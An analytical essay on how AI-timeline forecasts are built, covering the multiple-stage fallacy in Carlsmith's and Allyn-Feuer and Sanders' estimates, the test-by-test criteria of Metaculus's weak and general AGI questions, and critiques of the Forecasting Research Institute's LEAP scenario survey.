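The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can make almost anything look improbable. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at about 75%, and he won the nomination.

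In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low. He objects to treating the danger as a chain of conditions when catastrophe could happen in many ways. The objection to staged estimates covers three separate errors, and an estimate can contain any one of them without the others.

**Failing to condition on earlier stages.** Each probability must assume that every earlier stage has succeeded, and success should change the forecaster's view of the world. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two views of AI. If progress is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance. If it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Before any step happens, each therefore looks 60% likely, and multiplying ten of these figures gives 0.6%. The right answer is

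0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.174,

or about 17%. After three successes the forecaster should be nearly sure that progress is easy, and the fourth step has an 88% chance. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule change their minds too little, because imagining a surprise has less effect on them than living through one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of this danger. They say their figure for chip production would be substantially lower if they did not assume AGI was on the way. Conditioning lowered some of their other figures, because they expect the approach of AGI to make war and regulation more likely.

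But the order of the factors in their table is a problem. If companies have already built the robots, chips and power stations by 2043, no war or pandemic can have stopped them. If the table is read literally, then, the last five factors should be close to 100%, and the product should be about 1.1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that another order might make more sense, such as estimating chip production on the assumption that nothing derails it. If their 46% and the other early figures already make that assumption, the product remains 0.4%.

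**Treating optional stages as required.** The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed stages happen, which equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome requires every stage. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand that no fight took place, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out. For the same reason, Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

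A stage can also become unnecessary because another goes unusually well. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic compared the estimate to the mistake of assuming that five random quantities must all exceed their averages for their total to exceed its average. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, all five will exceed their averages only about 3% of the time, but their total will exceed its average half the time, because a high value can make up for a low one. Very efficient software could likewise make up for expensive chips.

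Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. This accounts for correlation between stages, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the outcome doesn't require every stage. The critic conceded that the 16% already allows for software much more efficient than the brain. The objection is therefore stronger against the separate requirements for algorithms and fast learning than against the cost estimate.

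**Reluctance to give probabilities near one.** A forecaster who gives each of ten stages a 60% probability gets a product of 0.6%. Raising each probability by a third, to 80%, makes the product almost eighteen times as large, at 10.7%.

| Probability of each stage | Product of six stages | Product of ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 26% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |

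Multiplying ten factors of about 58% each would give Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' result. Reaching 10%, the lowest of the judges' figures, would take ten factors of about 79% each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the probabilities this requires unreasonably high, but admit that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to produce low odds.

The pull towards an equal split that Prava and colleagues describe would cause this error. If a yes-or-no question draws answers a fifth of the way towards 50%, a forecaster who believes that a stage is 95% likely will say 86%. The product of ten such stages then falls from 60% to 22%. But the same pull raises the estimate for an unlikely stage, for example from 5% to 14%. It therefore biases a staged estimate downwards only if most of the stages are likely.

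### Replies to the charge

The chain rule is exact, so multiplying stages can't be a fallacy in itself. Jeff Kaufman (2016) made this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman had conditioned each figure on success at the earlier stages, and saw only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive for adding stages. He agrees that it is hard to imagine surprising successes fully, and that his first version mistakenly included too many "other" reasons for failure, which totalled 75%.

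Kaufman also objects that Yudkowsky had only two examples. Trump's victory is weak evidence against a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and the markets' 75% is better evidence of a mistake, but it concerns only one race. The cryonics estimate is about the distant future, so nobody can check it yet.

Direct estimates have problems too. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. Someone who finds an AI takeover easy to picture may not notice that it requires incentives, failed testing and a failed response to early accidents. The conjunction experiments support this concern.

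Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises to check whether the number of premises had affected his answer. He kept 65% for the systems being possible and affordable, and gave 35% to safe ones being much harder to build and 20% to dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%.

He also negated the premises, to see whether asking about good outcomes changed his answer. In the short version, the world escapes this kind of catastrophe if the systems aren't feasible (35%), if they are but safe ones aren't much harder to build (65%), or if neither of these holds but the dangerous ones don't cause a catastrophe (80%). The chance of escape is

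0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95,

which leaves about 5% for catastrophe. These checks show that his figures are consistent, but not that they are unbiased. Carlsmith deliberately made the versions agree and had grown used to the original premises. A better test would give each version to different people.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which listing many routes to an outcome makes it look too likely. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% and assigns that to each route gets about 40%. Critics who replace Carlsmith's chain with a list of ways to fail therefore need to be as careful with small probabilities as he needs to be with large ones.

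Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate how much a starting probability can depend on which futures are listed. In an appendix, they describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggest 2/22, or 9%, as one possible neutral starting point. They admit that someone who listed 20 futures with transformative AGI and two without could start at 91% instead.

### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

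Experiments on breaking estimates into factors have had mixed results. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported that multiplying factors made people's estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and they were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made their estimates worse. The quantities had known answers and were not probabilities of future events, so the results apply only indirectly to forecasts of AI.

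Tversky and Kahneman's students gave more consistent estimates when they estimated one part first, but consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate. The language models that Paleka and colleagues found to be both consistent and accurate may have just been better models overall.

Evidence from practice is more favourable, though weaker. Kaufman notes that businesses often estimate how many people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the rates for each step, and says that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project recalls that the top forecasters broke questions up this way all the time. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the project grew out of a tournament with hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical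 events. The method may not explain these forecasters' accuracy, and they had far more feedback than anyone forecasting 2070 will get.

A staged estimate deserves more trust than a direct one when people know more about the stages than about the outcome. This is true for a business that has records of each step. It is partly true for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, because forecasters can study past computing costs and how quickly factories have been built. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, nobody has a record of AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage and then either took over or didn't. Estimating that premise separately shows where people disagree, but provides no new evidence about whether it is true.

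Each stage must be necessary for the outcome, or the forecaster must add the probability of routes that skip a stage. Three or four broad stages are usually safer than ten narrow ones, because small errors in the same direction compound and each extra condition is harder to imagine. A forecaster who is reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95% or 99% should combine the likely stages into one.

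It also helps to write down a direct estimate before multiplying. If the direct estimate is 10% and the product is 0.4%, the forecaster can check which stages they left out of the direct estimate and which the outcome could happen without. If the gap comes from an overlooked requirement, such as cheap robots, the product is the better guide to the question as written. If it comes from cautious answers of 60% for each of ten stages, the forecaster has more reason to trust the direct estimate.

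## Questions that resolve only when every test is passed

A staged estimate shows its factors, so readers can dispute each one. Some forecasting questions have a similar list of conditions in their resolution criteria, but forecasters give only one date for the whole list. The best-known examples are two Metaculus questions that people often quote as AGI timelines. One is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and the other is about when the first "general" one will.

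Both questions were still open in mid-2026. The Metaculus median was then 3 September 2027 for the weak question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the general question, from about 1,900. The community gave a 50% chance that the weak question would resolve between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, and the same chance that the general one would resolve between 26 March 2028 and October 2036. Both medians had been later at the start of the year. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) put the weak one at February 2028, and *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* reports that the Metaculus median for AGI was 2033 in February 2026.

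### The criteria and how far AI has met them

The weak question resolves when someone has built, tested and publicly announced a single system that can pass four tests.

| Test in the weak question | Standing by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | Very probably within reach of current models |
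| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached, training limit unverified |
| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No known pass by a general system |

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game, so a developer can't just combine four specialised programs.

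Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But these are three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests.

Two of the three claims also look weaker against the written criteria. Winograd schemas are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". OpenAI reported WinoGrande scores of 77.7% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below the required 90%, though much stronger models have since appeared. GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers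 rarely disclose enough to check.

The Turing test is harder to settle. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a human and a program for five minutes and then say which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, when it was instructed to adopt a persona, as the human 73% of the time. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which judges try to expose the machine. A program that fools casual judges for five minutes may not fool skilled judges with more time. No one can win the medal itself, since the contest last ran in 2019. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous.

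The general question has a different list, again for one unified system.

| Test in the general question | Standing by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio | No known pass |
| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No known pass |
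| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and score at least 75% in every subject | Average reached, minimum for every subject less certain |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Very probably within reach, but developers seldom report it |

In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology. A model that made no mistakes in virology could therefore score below the 75% that the MMLU criterion requires in that subject, because its answers would not always match the faulty answer key.

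A system could resolve the general question while the weak question stays open, even though the names suggest that a general system must also be weakly general. This is possible because only the weak question includes Montezuma's Revenge.

### The arithmetic of the last test

A question that requires every test resolves on the date of the last one. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which a system first meets each requirement and keeps meeting it, the resolution date T is the latest of them:

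T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

P(T ≤ t) = P(T₁ ≤ t and T₂ ≤ t and T₃ ≤ t and T₄ ≤ t).

If a forecaster gives each of four tests an 80% chance of being passed by 2030, and the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the same advance would bring success in all four, so that either all are passed or none are, the chance is 80%. It could also be as low as 20%, if there is no possible future in which more than one test fails. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the chance of passing each test and still give 41% and 80% for passing all four.

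Requiring every test to be passed also delays the date by which the question has even odds of resolving. If four independent tests have identical prospects, the question reaches 50% only when each test reaches 84% (the fourth root of 0.5). Someone who expects each test to have even odds by 2028 should therefore give a later date for the question.

One difficult test can determine nearly all of the probability of passing every test. If three tests are each 99% likely to be passed by 2030 and the fourth is 30% likely, the chance of passing all four is between 27% and 30%, however closely the tests are linked, so further progress on the three easy tests can barely change it.

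For the weak question, that fourth test may be the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Points are scarce in the game, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recognised that it should fetch a key but couldn't carry out the moves, and scored zero, compared with a human score of 4,753.

Specialised programs do much better at the game. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two exploration algorithms reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of runs, typically after 42 or 43 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is at least 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit. Published game benchmarks for general models newer than GPT-4o don't necessarily test what the Metaculus question requires. *AtariBench* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 highest on average across 20 Atari games, but its runs last 30 seconds,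 which is far too short to show whether a model could learn to explore a pyramid in 100 hours.

The last test can also delay resolution after AI can pass it, because someone still has to try. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible?* suggested that if OpenAI could already build a suitable system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile. A company gains little from teaching its best model a game from 1984, and even less from keeping old SAT exams out of the training data. The date forecast for the weak question therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect a developer or hobbyist to make the attempt.

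The choice of game is fairly arbitrary, and other games would give very different dates. In late 2025, 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes by 29 April 2026. Another Metaculus question gave 19 May 2029 for an AI agent winning Portal 2 on its first run. A third gave July 2036 for reaching the main ending of The Talos Principle without being told that this was the goal. Only seven people had answered the third question, so its date means little in itself. But if the weak question had used that test, anyone who accepted the July 2036 median could not consistently have given it an earlier median.

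The April 2026 figure also complicates the view that Montezuma's Revenge alone delayed the forecast for the weak question. The weak question allows 200 times as much play, yet its median in early 2026 was nearly two years later than the narrower question's. The view could still be right, since a specialised program might learn the game well before a system that can also hold a conversation. Forecasters may also have seen the Turing test as a bigger obstacle than Mollick's count suggests. The gap could also reflect a more optimistic group, since the narrower question had only 62 forecasters.

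### Passing the tests without being AGI

A system could also meet every criterion and still fall short of what almost everyone expects from AGI. Most of the tests involve short tasks with clear instructions. None requires a system to run a project for a month, notice that its original plan was wrong or deal with a difficult client. A developer could train one neural network on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and to describe what it was doing in each. That network would arguably satisfy the "unified" requirement without being good at much else.

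Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have considered this possibility for the general question. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI, and it stood at 76%. The creator would look for fundamental limitations that stop the system from, say, running a company or developing medicines. The price is weak evidence because the market has few traders and one person decides the result, but it shows that some people expect a system to meet the criteria without being AGI.

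The question can also resolve too late. A system that automated most office work would transform the economy even if it couldn't assemble a model car. It might also fail the Turing test for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and identify the machine by its careful refusal. A developer could train a version that hides such signs, but the question doesn't resolve until someone has built and tested one.

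These problems also affect forecasts that depend on when such questions resolve. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median in mid-2026 was 28.1 months. If the Atari game test delays the resolution of the weak AGI question, the measured gap shrinks even though AI development has gone no faster.

### Whether forecasters answer the criteria or the title

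Metaculus users disagree about whether the community is forecasting when these written criteria will be met or when its own idea of AGI will arrive. Some doubt that most forecasters have read the criteria. They think the dates are far too early for criteria that limit how many SAT exams can be in the training data and test the system against determined judges. Others reply that regular users know how to look for differences between a question's title and its criteria. Metaculus also scores them on the criteria, which gives them a reason to read carefully.

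At least some forecasters read the resolution criteria. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. This is particularly strong evidence because the market's rules also required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived.

The history of the forecast is also evidence that the criteria matter. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when that Manifold market opened, but had moved to February 2028 by early 2026. In March 2026, Mollick observed that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). A later date makes more sense if forecasters were waiting for someone to pass a neglected test. If they were reporting how close AGI felt, several years of rapid progress should have brought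 the date forward. This evidence is not conclusive, because a forecast also moves later when its early dates pass without a resolution.

Other figures suggest that some people answer more loosely. Adding 28.1 months to the weak question's median gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for the first general AI. This order is odd because a superintelligence should be able to pass an exam and build a model car. It doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves, since only 357 people answered the superintelligence question and the sum of two medians need not be the median of the sum. Still, the order would be less surprising if many forecasters treated "weak AGI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" as impressions of progress rather than as specific lists of tests.

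An experiment could distinguish the two explanations much better. Metaculus could randomly show some forecasters only the title and others the full criteria. If both groups gave similar dates, either the criteria have little effect on forecasts or forecasters think passing the listed tests coincides with reaching AGI. A third group could estimate a separate date for each test and how closely the tests are linked, which would show whether the date for the whole list is consistent with the dates for its parts.

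An easier way to check whether forecasters follow the criteria or answer by intuition is to see how they react to sudden news. If a general model explored all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after 50 hours of play, forecasters who follow the criteria should move their dates considerably, while those who answer by intuition might hardly react. A model that completed a month of office work unaided should have more effect on the intuitive forecasters. Metaculus' edits to the criteria provide another check, because forecasters who rely on the question's title have no reason to respond to them.

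### Single tests and company announcements

A question with a single test avoids the arithmetic of combining several, and when its forecast date moves, readers know which test the change concerns. But one test rarely represents transformative AI well. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, makes this objection to using an adversarial Turing test. Judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and an AI that fooled them might have little economic effect, perhaps because it cost more than human labour or because regulation kept it out of use.

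Some prediction markets ask whether a company will say it has achieved AGI, rather than whether an AI passes tests of ability. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029 and 71% before 2030. The company must explicitly say that it has achieved AGI, so phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count, but the claim doesn't have to be verified.

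Because this question covers "any company", one attention-seeking start-up could be enough to resolve it, whereas the Metaculus lists require every test to be passed. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which concerns OpenAI alone, showed 44% before 2030 in April 2026. The 27-percentage-point difference may partly reflect the two months between the prices, but the market for any company should always be at least as high if the same kinds of statement count in both.

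Traders in these markets have to predict executives' wording. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Brockman's remark would probably not count under a rule that requires an explicit claim of achievement, but a slightly different sentence about the same model could have resolved the question. In June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* had shown a 12% chance on Polymarket.

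### The case for a list

Despite these problems, a list of tests has advantages over an undefined prediction. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade the prediction. The report judged two of its ten previous predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and stated that a prediction with several conditions should be graded on all of them, not just the easiest. A grader can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no stated conditions.

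A varied list is also harder for a narrow system to satisfy. The exploration algorithms in *TopoExplore* can find every room in Montezuma's Revenge but can't discuss an SAT problem. GPT-4o could do that but couldn't get the key in the game. Either could have passed a single well-chosen test, but requiring both abilities in one system excludes them. Some forecasters therefore think the Atari game is essential to the weak question and that the list would be far from AGI without it.

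This defence justifies combining different kinds of ability, but not every detail in the lists. Learning an unfamiliar game from the screen tests an ability that exams don't. Requiring at least 75% on a virology exam with a faulty answer key adds little evidence of generality, yet failing to reach that score can delay the general question's resolution just as long as a robot's inability to build the car.

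## Questions that ask forecasters to choose between whole scenarios

When a question requires an AI system to pass every test on a list, one neglected test, such as playing an old computer game, can keep the question open for years. An organiser can avoid this by describing several complete scenarios and asking forecasters which will match reality best. A single unpassed test then no longer decides the answer, but someone has to judge how well each scenario fits as a whole.

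The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in summer 2025, in the first survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey presented three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, which Murphy and colleagues describe in full.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews, but breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI cuts years of research to months or days and invents game-changing technologies |
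| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels, which the same AI also films and markets |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere a person can | Such cars exist | They are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
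| Household robots | They make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do these chores in any American home as well as most people | They work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

The descriptions cover what AI systems can do, not how widely people use them. An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a professional's pay in 2025 for the same working time. The system must also generally be as reliable as a professional. Each cell of the table therefore combines claims about skill, cost and reliability.

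Murphy and colleagues expected some panelists to foresee fast progress in some areas and slow progress in others. They asked these panelists to choose the scenario that best represented their views "in sum", but did not say how to weigh the areas. Suppose that in 2030 research and software match the rapid scenario, writing matches the moderate one and household robots match the slow one. Three panelists who agree on these facts could still choose different scenarios. One who counts areas would choose "rapid", since it fits two of the four. One who averages them would choose "moderate", and one who judges progress by its weakest area would choose "slow".

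Such a mixture is plausible. In May 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. As of April, no model had reached that rate on tasks longer than an hour and a half. Household robots may take much longer. In December 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general-purpose household robot was mid-2032.

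### The missing words "best matching"

On average, experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, leaving about half for the moderate one. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard published *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post that grew to include three objections to these figures.

One objection was that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it reported the results. Its announcement gave a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The survey had asked only which description would be the closest match. If AI outcompeted every software engineer but wrote mediocre novels, the world might still be closer to "rapid" than to "moderate", so it could count towards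 the 23% even though part of the "rapid" description was false.

If the whole description came true, "rapid" would clearly be the best match. But "rapid" could also fit best without the whole description coming true, so the complete scenario may be much less probable than "rapid" fitting best. Connacher Murphy, first author of the institute's report, soon agreed in the discussion under Bouchard's post that the results should include the qualification.

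### A vote share reported as a probability

Bouchard next objected that the 23% wasn't a probability. Forecasters had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will later say. To resolve the question, the institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches progress to date. If the panel has changed a lot or no longer exists, the institute will recruit one with a similar mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts.

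Bouchard compared the mistake to confusing a candidate's predicted vote share with their chance of winning. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, their chance of winning may be 70% or 90%, but it is not 55%.

The blogger titotal took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Three questions are easy to confuse: whether progress will be rapid, whether "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The institute asked about the share, but a footnote in its report described the question as one about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, and the main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

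titotal's example shows how far the chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that the panel's most common choice is "rapid". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the forecaster is 90% sure that the panel will choose "rapid". If it isn't, the forecaster still sees a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly choose "rapid". The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

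0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. The difference doesn't depend on the panel leaning towards "rapid". With a 10% chance of a mistake in either direction, the result is 28%. Because the forecaster thinks rapid progress unlikely, there are more chances to see it wrongly than to miss it.

titotal writes that the two figures agree only if the forecaster considers the panel infallible. In fact, they also agree if the two kinds of mistake cancel out. With a belief of 20%, for example, a panel that recognises rapid progress 80% of the time and wrongly sees it 5% of the time gives 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05, which is again 20%.

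When the question asks what share of the panel will choose a scenario, the best answer also depends on how the organiser scores answers. Suppose the same forecaster expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The table compares two possible answers.

| Answer | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.1 | 1,127 |
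| 36% | 24.7 | 868 |

Absolute error is the distance in percentage points between the answer and the actual share. If the forecaster raises the answer from 20% to 21%, the error has a 77% chance of growing by one point and a 23% chance of shrinking by one point, so the best answer is 20%, the median of the possible shares. Under squared error, a miss of 70 points counts as 4,900 and a miss of 16 points as 256, so the forecaster does better by accepting a small miss in the likely case to reduce the large miss in the unlikely one. The best answer is then the mean, 36%. titotal's own example, with a panel of 57 people and slightly different figures, gives 20% and 35%. According to titotal, the institute uses squared error.

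Bouchard asked how a forecaster should answer if they see a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological explosion by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. The share of the panel choosing "rapid" would then be either 100% or 0%. The forecaster's best answer is 51% under squared error and 100% under absolute error. A forecast vote share can therefore equal the scenario's probability only if the scoring rule favours the mean, the forecaster answers accordingly, and the panel's mistakes are absent or cancel out.

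The same arithmetic works in reverse. If a panelist followed the squared-error rule and answered 23%, the belief about rapid progress implied by that answer depends on how well they expect the panel to judge such progress.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
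| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

These opinions are invented, but none is absurd, and the survey didn't collect the panel's actual views on these points. The published average is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs about AI, including probabilities both below and above 23%.

Some respondents probably also didn't answer the question about shares as worded. The question and its scenarios fill about three and a half pages, and the wording isn't repeated at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had confused the expected share with the chance that a scenario would win the vote. titotal argues that if the institute's own researchers mixed up the questions in their report, many respondents probably did too. One person's account doesn't show how common the mistake was, but nobody can correct the answers without knowing who made it.

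### No option below "slow"

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow scenario includes robots that do household chores and AI that matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 far below one in 1,000. A panelist who expected AI to stall had no better option than "slow", so the 28% combines people who expected useful household robots with people who expected hardly any improvement.

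Other organisations have included a lower option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the lowest, capabilities stay largely unchanged. The LEAP report's summary described its slow scenario similarly, as a plateau near current levels with few improvements, but the scenario itself included considerably more progress.

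Bouchard worried that starting the scale so high would pull answers upwards. Bouchard argued that the slow scenario was ambitious, citing the Metaculus forecast for household robots and a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for optimism about the technology, who expected humanoid robots for chores around 2035. The Metaculus comparison isn't exact, because that question includes requirements that the slow scenario doesn't. All this evidence concerns robots, and Bouchard's concern looks weaker for software after the progress of 2026.

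In 2025, readers disagreed about how ambitious the slow scenario was. Murphy said some people thought AI had already achieved it. One panelist even wrote that existing technology could achieve the moderate scenario, though they were less sure about the robots. When people disagree this much about the present, they can give the same answer while expecting very different things. A commenter suggested defining "slow" as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately how capable current systems were.

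Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the answers showed little sign of the problem. He argued that if most experts had found the slow scenario wildly optimistic, they should have given it most of the weight, since anything below it would also count as "slow", but they gave it 28%. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from one version of the question, because the scenarios may have shaped the answers Tereick cited. The 28% figure is good evidence that the experts who answered didn't think the slow scenario was hard to reach. It doesn't show what they would have said if the list had included a lower option, and Tereick agreed that the institute could have included one.

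The public's answers are another reason for caution. On most LEAP questions, members of the public expected less progress than experts, yet they gave the rapid scenario 26%, slightly more than the experts did. Partition dependence may have pulled their answers towards a third for each option, or they may have expected the panel to be more optimistic than they were themselves. Randomly giving some respondents a fourth option would help to separate these explanations.

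### The institute's replies and its correction

The institute defended the question by saying that it wants to learn which forecasters are accurate, so it needs answers it can score. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes will be on record. Murphy cited earlier research on scoring people by what others say, and said this method lets the institute reward careful forecasts on a subject with no objective answer.

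This is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answers still aren't probabilities of rapid progress. The same survey asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which compares technologies by their effect on society. The institute will never score that question and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead, so the need for scoring didn't prevent it from asking panelists directly about progress as well.

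Ezra Karger, another of the institute's researchers, argued that the panel's collective judgment deserves more trust than any individual's. He imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. One forecaster may answer 50% because they think rapid progress has even odds and the panel will recognise it, while another may think the panel will choose at random. Separate questions about AI progress and the panel's judgment would distinguish the two.

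Murphy responded to the complaint about the missing option by saying that "best matching" covers worlds slower than "slow" and faster than "rapid". He said the question wasn't meant to measure extreme outcomes and that he wouldn't use it for that himself. He also said that adding scenarios would make the survey more tiring and the answers worse. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities for this question, but that also took up respondents' time. He acknowledged that some of his colleagues found the scenario questions much less convincing than the survey's other questions.

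Murphy is right that the option "slow" formally includes stagnation, which makes the list complete. But the descriptions may still have influenced people's answers, and grouping stagnation under "slow" hides how many people expected it.

Finally, the institute argued that its conclusions didn't depend on this question. Karger pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this and stressed that the criticism concerned one question out of 18. But only a handful of the 18 were about AI progress in general, and the institute had cited this one twice in its announcement. Readers who wanted a single figure for the chance of dramatic change by 2030 were likely to use its result.

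By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and the announcement. In the corrected passage, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Restoring "best matching" and the vote share makes the description accurate, but it can't recover the beliefs of panelists who had answered a different question.

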